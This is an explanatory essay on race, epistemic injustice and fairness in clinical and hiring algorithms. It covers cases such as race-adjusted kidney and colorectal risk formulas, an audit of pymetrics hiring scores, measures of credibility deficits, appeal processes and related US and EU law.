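Even with a good label, an input can mean different things for different patients. Doctors ask whether a parent or sibling has had colorectal cancer because a family history of the disease raises the patient's risk and often leads to earlier screening. A record that shows no family history may mean that no close relative had the disease, that the patient didn't know, or that nobody asked. Several studies have found that doctors' records of family history are better for white patients.

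Imagine 10,000 Black and 10,000 white patients. In each group, 2,000 have an affected relative. Over ten years, 5% of people with an affected relative develop the cancer, and 1% of everyone else does. The records list all 2,000 family histories for the white patients but only 500 for the Black patients.

That leaves 8,000 white patients without a recorded history. None of them has an affected relative, so 80 develop cancer, or 1%. Among the Black patients, 9,500 have no recorded history, but 1,500 of these have an affected relative. Cancer develops in 75 of those 1,500 and in 80 of the other 8,000, for a total of 155, or 1.6% of the 9,500.

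A model that ignores race assigns all 17,500 people without a recorded history the same risk, 1.3%. This is too high for the white patients and too low for the Black patients. If a clinic offers early screening to everyone with a predicted risk above 1.5%, it will leave out all 9,500 Black patients in this group, although their average risk is above that threshold. A model that includes race can learn the two rates separately.

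In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested this idea on 77,836 adults from a study in the southern United States. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet they were slightly more likely to develop the disease within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

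The researchers built two models with the same medical inputs. One left out race, while the other included it and could weight family history differently for each group. In the model without race, a reported family history multiplied any participant's odds of cancer by 1.26. In the model with race, it multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and by 1.02, almost no change, for Black participants.

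Including race only slightly improved how well the model ranked participants by cancer risk. The chance that it ranked a random person who got cancer above a random person who did not rose from 60.6% to 61.3%. But including race changed who counted as high-risk. Black people were 69.1% of the participants, and their share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4% when the model included race.

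Missing family histories cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose an affected relative multiplied everyone's odds by 1.8 and the records missed some relatives at random. To bring the figure for Black participants down to 1.02, about 96% of those without a recorded history would need to have an affected relative, which is not believable. Chance may have contributed, and some people may have reported a relative's cancer wrongly. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other statistical effects could contribute, but they found similar results when they coded family history in other ways. They also attribute Black participants' higher overall risk to several causes, including unequal screening and access to care. Including race in this model therefore seems to correct for more than bad records.

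The correction also has a drawback. In the model, relative to a white participant who reports no family history, a white participant who reports one has 1.80 times the odds of cancer, while a Black participant who reports one has only about 1.40 times the odds. Nearly all of the Black participant's increase comes from race, not the report. A Black woman who nursed her mother through colon cancer knows her family history as well as anyone does, yet reporting it barely changes the model's estimate of her risk. She has a credibility deficit, which can happen even if no one involved is prejudiced.

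Asking her better questions would help more than improving the formula. A clinic could ask which relative was ill and at what age, and could record "don't know" separately from "no". Doctors who confirm a family history could also treat it as a reason for early screening, whatever the model's score.

### A formula that made kidneys look healthier

Doctors estimate how well a person's kidneys work from the level of creatinine in the blood. Muscles produce this waste product and healthy kidneys remove it, so a high level can mean that the kidneys are failing or that the patient has a lot of muscle. Black Americans have higher creatinine on average, and researchers assumed this was because they had more muscle. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard calculation therefore raised a Black patient's estimated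 kidney function by about 16%.

Suppose two patients of the same age and sex have the same blood result, which gives an estimated kidney function of 18 before any adjustment for race. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. The white patient qualifies, but the adjustment raises the Black patient's estimate to 20.9, so that patient has to get sicker first. The formula gives the same evidence of illness less weight because the patient is Black.

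Even if Black people did have more muscle on average, the adjustment would be a poor way to account for it, because it added the same 16% for a Black bodybuilder and a frail Black pensioner, and nothing for a white bodybuilder. Doctors can instead test for cystatin C, another substance in the blood, whose level depends much less on muscle.

Kidney specialists had begun to drop race from the calculation by 2021. Horsfall and colleagues say that the adjustment had delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. From January 2023, the American transplant system required hospitals to identify Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and to credit them with the lost waiting time. By March 2024, more than 14,000 patients had received credits averaging about two years, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing.

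Removing race from lung tests has had more mixed effects. These tests compare how much air a person can breathe out with what is normal for similar people, and for decades race was one of the traits used to decide who was similar. The practice goes back to Samuel Cartwright, the physician who invented drapetomania. He measured lower lung capacity in enslaved Black people than in free white people and took this as proof that Black people were suited to slavery. In 2023, the main European and American societies of lung specialists endorsed equations that leave race out.

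With the new equations, the same breath from a Black patient counts as further below normal. This can help patients who need a doctor to recognise that they are ill. Horsfall and colleagues report estimates that twice as many Black adults would qualify for compensation for damaged lungs, and that Black candidates for a lung transplant would wait 4.3 fewer days. But the change can also count against patients who must be judged healthy enough for surgery. When researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, it reduced referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%. This would deny needed treatment to any patients who could have survived the operation, though the old equations would have endangered any who could not.

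### What the race variable corrects

Horsfall and colleagues report that a 2024 review by a US government health agency concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race depend on the clinical context. That is right, but it doesn't tell a developer what to look for. Based on these cases, a developer could ask what difference between patients race is meant to capture, and whether the error is in an input or in the label.

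In the colorectal study, the suspected error was in an input. The label came from follow-up surveys, cancer registries and death records, which do not depend on whether a doctor asked about a patient's family history. The model could therefore learn from the recorded cancers that a missing family history was weaker evidence of low risk for Black patients.

If the label is wrong, including race as an input can make a model's predictions worse. In the hypothetical migraine example, the illness was equally common in both groups, but the records missed far more cases in group B. A model given each person's group would score people in group B lower because their migraines were recorded less often. Zink and colleagues likewise warn that adjusting for race may not help when a model predicts a biased label.

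Leaving race out does not fix a bad label either. The health-cost software never used race, yet it underestimated the needs of sick Black patients. When race stands in for something doctors can measure, such as the effect of muscle on a blood test, they should measure that instead.

### Designing to repair past harm

The aim so far has been to describe patients more accurately. *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), by two sociologists and a computer scientist, argues that this is not enough. It proposes that algorithms should direct resources to people who lack them because of past injustice, and that developers should sometimes abandon a system altogether. This goes further than Hellman's principle, which gives people a reason not to compound an injustice but does not require them to undo it.

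Under the proposal, ignoring race, gender and similar traits does not make a system fair. One example is a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. The company removed applicants' gender from the data, but the tool had learned from ten years of male-dominated hiring, and it marked down applicants who had attended women's colleges. Amazon eventually abandoned it. The authors blame "algorithmic idealism", by which they mean designing systems as if society already rewarded people on merit.

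Legal reparations normally require an identifiable wrongdoer, an identifiable victim and a link between them, so some theorists, including Iris Marion Young, doubt that reparations fit structural injustice. *Algorithmic Reparation* accepts that the fit is uneasy but argues that the legal model is too narrow, because most structural harm has no single culprit. This explains why repair can begin without identifying someone to blame, but it doesn't settle who should receive how much.

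That gap matters for the objection from equal treatment. Suppose two patients have equally painful and equally damaged knees, and a hospital can operate on only one this year. Choosing the Black patient to make up for past neglect would disadvantage a white patient who may have had no part in it. Race is also only a rough guide to who suffered the neglect. As with Táíwò's point about deference, the Black patients who reach a leading hospital may be among those least harmed by injustice.

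The objection has much less force when a change only corrects a measurement. If the knee model is more accurate than the old grade, a white patient who drops down the list was not entitled to the higher place, because it came from a measuring error.

One objection is that building repair into a system will make its predictions less accurate, which can hurt the people it is meant to help. If a hospital added points to every Black patient's knee score, surgeons would operate on some people whose pain came from somewhere else. This is a good reason to build repair into the decision instead of the score, for example by paying for more operations in neglected areas. But the objection fails when "accuracy" means agreement with a bad label. Changing the label from costs to illness would make software worse at predicting costs but better at finding sick people.

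Grote and Keeling defend "affirmative algorithms", which work better for disadvantaged groups than for others. They imagine a doctor who is right about 90% of white patients and 70% of Black patients, and an algorithm with the opposite accuracy. If the algorithm assessed all the Black patients and the doctor all the white ones, accuracy would be 90% for both groups. Grote and Keeling reject this arrangement because it could be degrading and would give the doctor no reason to improve. They would rather have both assess every patient, with the doctor deferring to the algorithm when the doctor is unsure and the algorithm is confident. They think fairness depends on the final decisions, so a biased algorithm can be acceptable if it leads to fair decisions.

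The credit for lost waiting time may be the best model for reparation, although it needed no new algorithm. Hospitals could identify the patients whom the formula had delayed and calculate how much waiting time each had lost. The credit did not change the estimates of kidney function, and it gave Black patients only the place in the queue that a white patient with the same blood results would already have had. It did not increase the supply of kidneys, so some other patients had to wait longer.

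## How to audit for epistemic harm and let people answer back

An audit is a systematic check of what a system does, ideally by people who did not build it. Most audits for racial bias compare results, such as how many people of each race the system selects. These comparisons can reveal patterns that no single applicant or patient could see, but they seldom show why a pattern exists or whether anyone listened to the people who lost out.

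### An audit of hiring software

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied the recommendations of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. Their data cover about 3.4 million people, who submitted 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in that role play from how random people in its database play. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the software recommends those who score above 0.5. The software did not recommend about 42% of applications. The researchers treat this as rejection because a position attracted 2,404 applications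 on average, too many for a recruiter to read.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American law on job discrimination, has long used a "four-fifths rule". A selection process needs scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The first rate is 90% of the second, so the software passes.

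The result changed when the researchers examined each position separately. 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. The failing positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these jobs at the same rate as each job's most successful group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

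Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains how an average can hide this. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job. The software recommends 70 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse job, but 30 Black and 50 white applicants for the finance job. Overall it recommends half of each group, even though it recommends Black applicants for the finance job at only 60% of the rate for white applicants.

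The software also tended to reject the same people repeatedly. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and among those who applied for ten, 4% received none. If every employer had independently turned down 42% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and less than 0.1%. This comparison is rough because some positions reject more people than others, but the excess remained when the researchers allowed for that. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies.

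To find out whether some people were unsuitable for any job, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 of the applicants with 495 models. Each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. The software would therefore have recommended the people it always rejected if they had applied for certain other jobs. These figures cover applicants of every race, so repeated rejection is not in itself evidence of a racial wrong.

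### What the audit leaves unknown

The study cannot explain why the software gave some groups lower scores. If a company's current staff are mostly white because of past discrimination, a model trained on them might learn ways of playing the games that are more common among white people. The games might instead measure a real skill affected by unequal schooling, or nothing that matters for the job. The researchers had no independent information about how good the applicants were or whether the games predict good work. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, so the researchers expect they undercounted the affected positions.

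Stanford HAI writes in its summary that these tools "increase racial bias". The evidence doesn't show an increase, because nobody knows whom the same employers would have chosen without the software.

A low score is not a testimonial injustice either, since people playing a game are not telling anyone anything. Any epistemic wrong is more likely to come afterwards, for example if, because of the score, no recruiter opens a CV that describes ten years of relevant experience. This resembles Dotson's testimonial quieting. To detect it, an auditor would have to count how many qualified applicants of each race had their CVs read, which comparing recommendations does not show.

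### Three reasons to ask whether a system is fair

Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that researchers spend too much effort defining fairness and should first decide what a particular inquiry is for. It may aim to investigate how a system treats people, to prove and measure a harm that someone has already identified, or to improve the system. They leave it to later research to match existing fairness measures to these aims, but the hiring study shows why the choice matters.

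An investigator should search widely and accept some false leads, because overlooking a biased model is worse than examining a fair one. Bommasani and colleagues tested 772 positions for a gap affecting Black applicants, and 136 failed. In so many tests, some positions will fail by chance, and 82 remained after a standard statistical correction for this. An investigator deciding which models to examine more closely should start with the full 136.

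Someone who wants to prove harm needs the shorter list and a specific description of the harm. Unequal recommendation rates may be enough to open a discrimination case, but they do not show that the employer gave applicants' own accounts too little weight.

Improving a hiring system requires a target that data about its present state cannot provide. To set one, an employer might look for another model that predicts good work as well as the current one but has a smaller racial gap, or have recruiters read a random sample of rejected CVs and count the strong candidates.

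Edenberg and Wood illustrate the difference between describing and improving with an image search for "CEO". In 2022 women led 15% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States, so accurate results show mostly men, and mostly white men. They suggest that more varied results might sometimes be better, because they could weaken assumptions about what a leader looks like.

Such results could mislead people. Americans already overestimate how equal Black and white families are in income and wealth, and a page of varied executives might encourage the same mistake about who runs companies. Edenberg and Wood answer that the aim is to draw attention to real leaders whom people overlook, not to invent an imaginary world. They also accept that a search engine can't determine whether a user wants statistics or role models. A varied page with the true percentages at the top might serve both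 purposes.

### Measuring the gap between ideal and actual

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a measure designed for epistemic harm. They define an epistemic deficit as

Δ = |I* − I|,

where I* is the ideal condition, I is the actual one, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. For testimonial injustice, I* is the speaker's reliability and I is the credibility the hearer assigns. If a witness has a reliability of 0.8 and a court gives her a credibility of 0.5, the deficit is 0.3.

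Quaresmini and colleagues fit twelve kinds of epistemic injustice into this form. For testimonial smothering, I* is what a speaker could safely share and I is what the speaker actually shares. They count a deficit as an injustice only if it is systematic and reflects prejudice about identity, so a deficit of 0.3 from a single innocent mistake would not count.

One problem is that the formula treats excess and deficit alike. Suppose the witness contradicts a police officer whose reliability is 0.5 and whose credibility in court is 0.8. The officer's score is |0.5 − 0.8|, which is also 0.3. An auditor comparing the scores would conclude that the court had treated the witness and the officer equally, when it had believed the wrong person. Quaresmini and colleagues recognise that one person's excess can cause another's deficit, but leave modelling this to future work. A simple fix is to keep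 the sign of the difference, so that the witness scores +0.3 and the officer −0.3. The auditor should then report deficits and excesses separately, because they would cancel out in an average.

The other problem is that somebody has to supply the ideal value. Imagine that 100 Black tenants report damp and 80 of them are right. Because inspectors doubt the tenants, they visit too few flats and confirm only 50 reports. An auditor who relies on the inspectors' records will put the tenants' reliability at 0.5, although the true figure is 0.8. If the council also gives their reports a credibility of 0.5, the measured deficit is zero. The inspectors' disbelief has lowered the ideal value along with the credibility, just as errors in records can make a biased model look accurate. Quaresmini and colleagues call the validity of such stand-in measures "a central challenge".

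An auditor who doesn't know how reliable a statement is can sometimes still test a system by giving it the same statement in two dialects, as Hofmann and colleagues did. Any difference in the ratings then comes from the dialect. The test does not show which rating is right, and it works only where the auditor can change the sign of race without changing the evidence.

### From one person to a population

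To describe how a system treats many people, Quaresmini and colleagues borrow measures of inequality from economics. One is the Gini index,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |vᵢ − vⱼ| / (2N²m),

where N is the number of people, vᵢ is how much person i has of something such as credibility or attention, and m is the average. The index is 0 when everyone has the same amount. For four people with credibilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, it is about 0.17.

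If all four are equally reliable, an index of 0.17 suggests something is wrong. But if the hearer lowered everyone's credibility to 0.4, the index would fall to 0 even though the hearer would underrate all four. The original index would be 0.17 whether the two people with low credibility were both Black or one was Black and one white.

A dissimilarity index measures this second kind of pattern. It adds up the differences between two groups' shares in each category and halves the total. The index is 1 if both Black speakers are in the low-credibility category and both white speakers are in the high one, and 0 if each category contains one Black and one white speaker.

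Quaresmini and colleagues tested these measures on a simulated social network of 100 users in two equal groups, in which users mainly influenced others in their own group. Over 50 time steps, the platform either left the network alone, repeatedly boosted one group's influence, or boosted a random half of the users. The random boost made attention more unequal overall, as measured by the Gini index, than the targeted boost did. But only the targeted boost substantially raised the dissimilarity index for attention, because it favoured one group. An auditor who used only the Gini index would have judged the random boost worse and missed the advantage to one group.

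The simulation gives good reason to use more than one index. It does not test the deficit formula, because it measures how unevenly attention and opinions are spread without comparing them with an ideal. Applying the indices to opinions is also odd, because a user with an opinion value of 0.9 does not have more of anything worth having than a user at 0.1. A wide spread of opinions may therefore be ordinary disagreement.

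### What makes an appeal count

Even a good audit describes only groups, so a person with a wrong score also needs a way to challenge it. In Glenn Rodríguez's case, the company behind COMPAS could have corrected the wrong answer on his assessment and run the program again. That would have shown him how much the mistake changed his score without revealing the program's secret weights.

People can't appeal unless they know that a system scored them, what it was supposed to predict, and what information it used. A message such as "you did not meet our criteria" gives an applicant nothing to dispute. It would be more useful to learn that a poor result in one memory game lowered the score from 0.6 to 0.4.

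People also need to be able to submit information the form has no place for. An applicant might explain that a child interrupted the game, or might send evidence of having done the same job for years. The reviewer must have the time to consider this and the authority to change the result. It would help if reviewers recorded their view of the person's account before seeing the score, because people tend to rely too heavily on automated results. In the British Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software showed money missing from local branches. The people who ran the branches could deny taking it, but courts convicted hundreds based on the software's figures.

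A correction must also reach everyone who uses the information. Pymetrics stores the results of its games and lets people play again only after 330 days. If one employer accepts an applicant's explanation and offers an interview, the bad result can still count against that applicant at every other employer that uses the software.

The success rate of appeals is a poor test of whether the appeals process is fair. Like the rejection rate for witness statements, it leaves out people who stay silent because they expect not to be believed. An auditor would also need to estimate how many wrongly rejected applicants of each race never appealed.

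### When an appeal leaves the system unchanged

A patient whose needs the health-cost software underestimated might persuade a hospital to give her extra care. But the next patient who is equally ill will still get a low score, because the software predicts costs. In *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare*, Hardalupas (2024) therefore argues that people must be able to contest the concepts and labels behind a decision as well as the decision itself.

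Hardalupas uses "epistemic calcification" to describe how an institution's way of understanding a problem becomes difficult to change. For example, developers who train a program to diagnose skin conditions from photographs treat pictures as the only evidence and leave out how the skin feels to the patient. Hardalupas also discusses Os Keyes's research on programs that diagnose autism. The developers of these programs rely on the views of carers and clinicians, and describe autistic people as lacking understanding of themselves. An autistic person who rejects that description cannot correct it by appealing against a diagnosis, because the diagnosis may be right by the program's own criteria.

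Long COVID shows what this kind of challenge can achieve. Many doctors did not believe that symptoms could last so long, so patients collected evidence from one another and developed the concept themselves, and medical journals later adopted it. But a model trained on earlier diagnosis codes would have had no label for the condition, no matter how many patients appealed.

Hardalupas argues from examples and does not measure whether institutions that use AI change more slowly than others. Institutions can become just as rigid without AI. For example, doctors used a short formula to adjust kidney results for race for many years. Software can also be easier to change than people's habits, as the new label for the health-cost software showed. Hardalupas replies that some bias remained, and asks whether the software was there to help patients or to save money. The question about purpose is the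 stronger reply, because a hospital that mainly wants to control costs has no reason to replace a label that predicts them well.

Appeals can still help change a system if someone studies them together. A hospital could record the reason for each successful appeal and review the label when the same fault keeps appearing. Patients' groups and regulators would also need a way to challenge the label without waiting for an individual to appeal.

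### The costs of consultation

Developers could avoid some of these disputes by consulting the people affected before they build anything. *Algorithmic injustice* (Birhane, 2021) criticises the field for concentrating on technical fixes to models and datasets, and argues that ethics should start from the lived experience of the people these systems harm most. In *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, similarly thinks workers can tell employers which tools would improve their jobs and which would not. Burrows also advises employers to test any tool on their own data and monitor its effects.

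People learn different things from lived experience and from statistics. No applicant could have learned from a few rejections that a model recommended Black people at less than 80% of the rate for white people. But an applicant might know why a game was confusing, which four million rows of data did not show.

What developers ask people also matters. One proposal for medical AI is to let patients choose a system's goal, such as a better quality of life rather than a longer life. Hardalupas objects that this consults patients about their values but leaves the facts to doctors and machines. Patients also know things about their illness, and asking only about their preferences does not treat them as knowers.

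Consultation can itself be unfair. The philosopher Nora Berenstain calls it "epistemic exploitation" when marginalised people are expected to educate others about oppression, usually without pay and sometimes at a risk to themselves. Even a well-meant rule can have this effect. If a hospital with 5 Black and 45 white volunteers sets up 20 five-person panels, each with one Black member, the Black volunteers have to serve on an average of four panels each, while the white volunteers average fewer than two.

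The panels may also be token gestures. If the hospital has already bought the software, the members can only comment on it. One Black member may have to speak for all Black patients, like the student in Davis's seminar, and deferring to that person would still leave out those who never get invited. The hospital could reduce these problems by paying panel members, recruiting beyond its usual volunteers, and consulting the panel before it chooses a label. It should also publish what it changed in response to the panel, and be willing to hear that it should not use the system at all.

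### What the law requires

None of the main laws on automated decisions mentions epistemic injustice, so any protection is indirect. In the United States, the most important for hiring is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It prohibits intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a practice has unequal effects on different groups, even if they are unintended. An employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it, but the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have worked as well.

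Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, says the question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires. This is partly a question about knowledge, because to answer it an employer would have to find out whether the games predict good work, which Bommasani and colleagues could not determine.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 not to pursue such cases, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Transportation Department dropped its rule in June 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

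Also in June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact is unconstitutional. The Justice Department says that the EEOC's guidelines pressure employers to discriminate by race. An employer who fears a lawsuit over any gap might select people by race to close it. But the employer can answer the lawsuit by showing that its test measures an ability the job requires.

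The opinion did not change the statute. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, says private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. The EEOC also plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to Ogletree Deakins, employers who have validated their tests would then lose a protection but remain open to claims. In October the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about race in middle school admissions, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the decision could affect employment law too.

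In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports employers file on the make-up of their workforces. Without these reports, the agency would know less about where racial gaps exist, although they could not have revealed the repeated rejections because they do not follow individual applicants.

Some states and cities have their own rules. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Bommasani and colleagues point out that employers can largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and that the city's official example seems to combine data from different jobs and employers. The pymetrics software could pass such an audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. Colorado's 2024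 act went further, with rights to an explanation, to correct personal data and to appeal, but legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. In *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, Brown (2026) reports fears that federal policy will make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI.

The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk. Companies will have to examine their training data for bias and arrange human oversight, and people will be able to ask for an explanation of some decisions. Bommasani and colleagues give the original start date for the high-risk duties, 2 August 2026, which may no longer hold. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest.

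An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, comes closer to dealing with epistemic harm. When a company makes a significant decision entirely by automated means, the person affected can usually demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A rejected applicant may therefore have a right to speak, but the regulation sets no standard for how far the reviewer must believe them.
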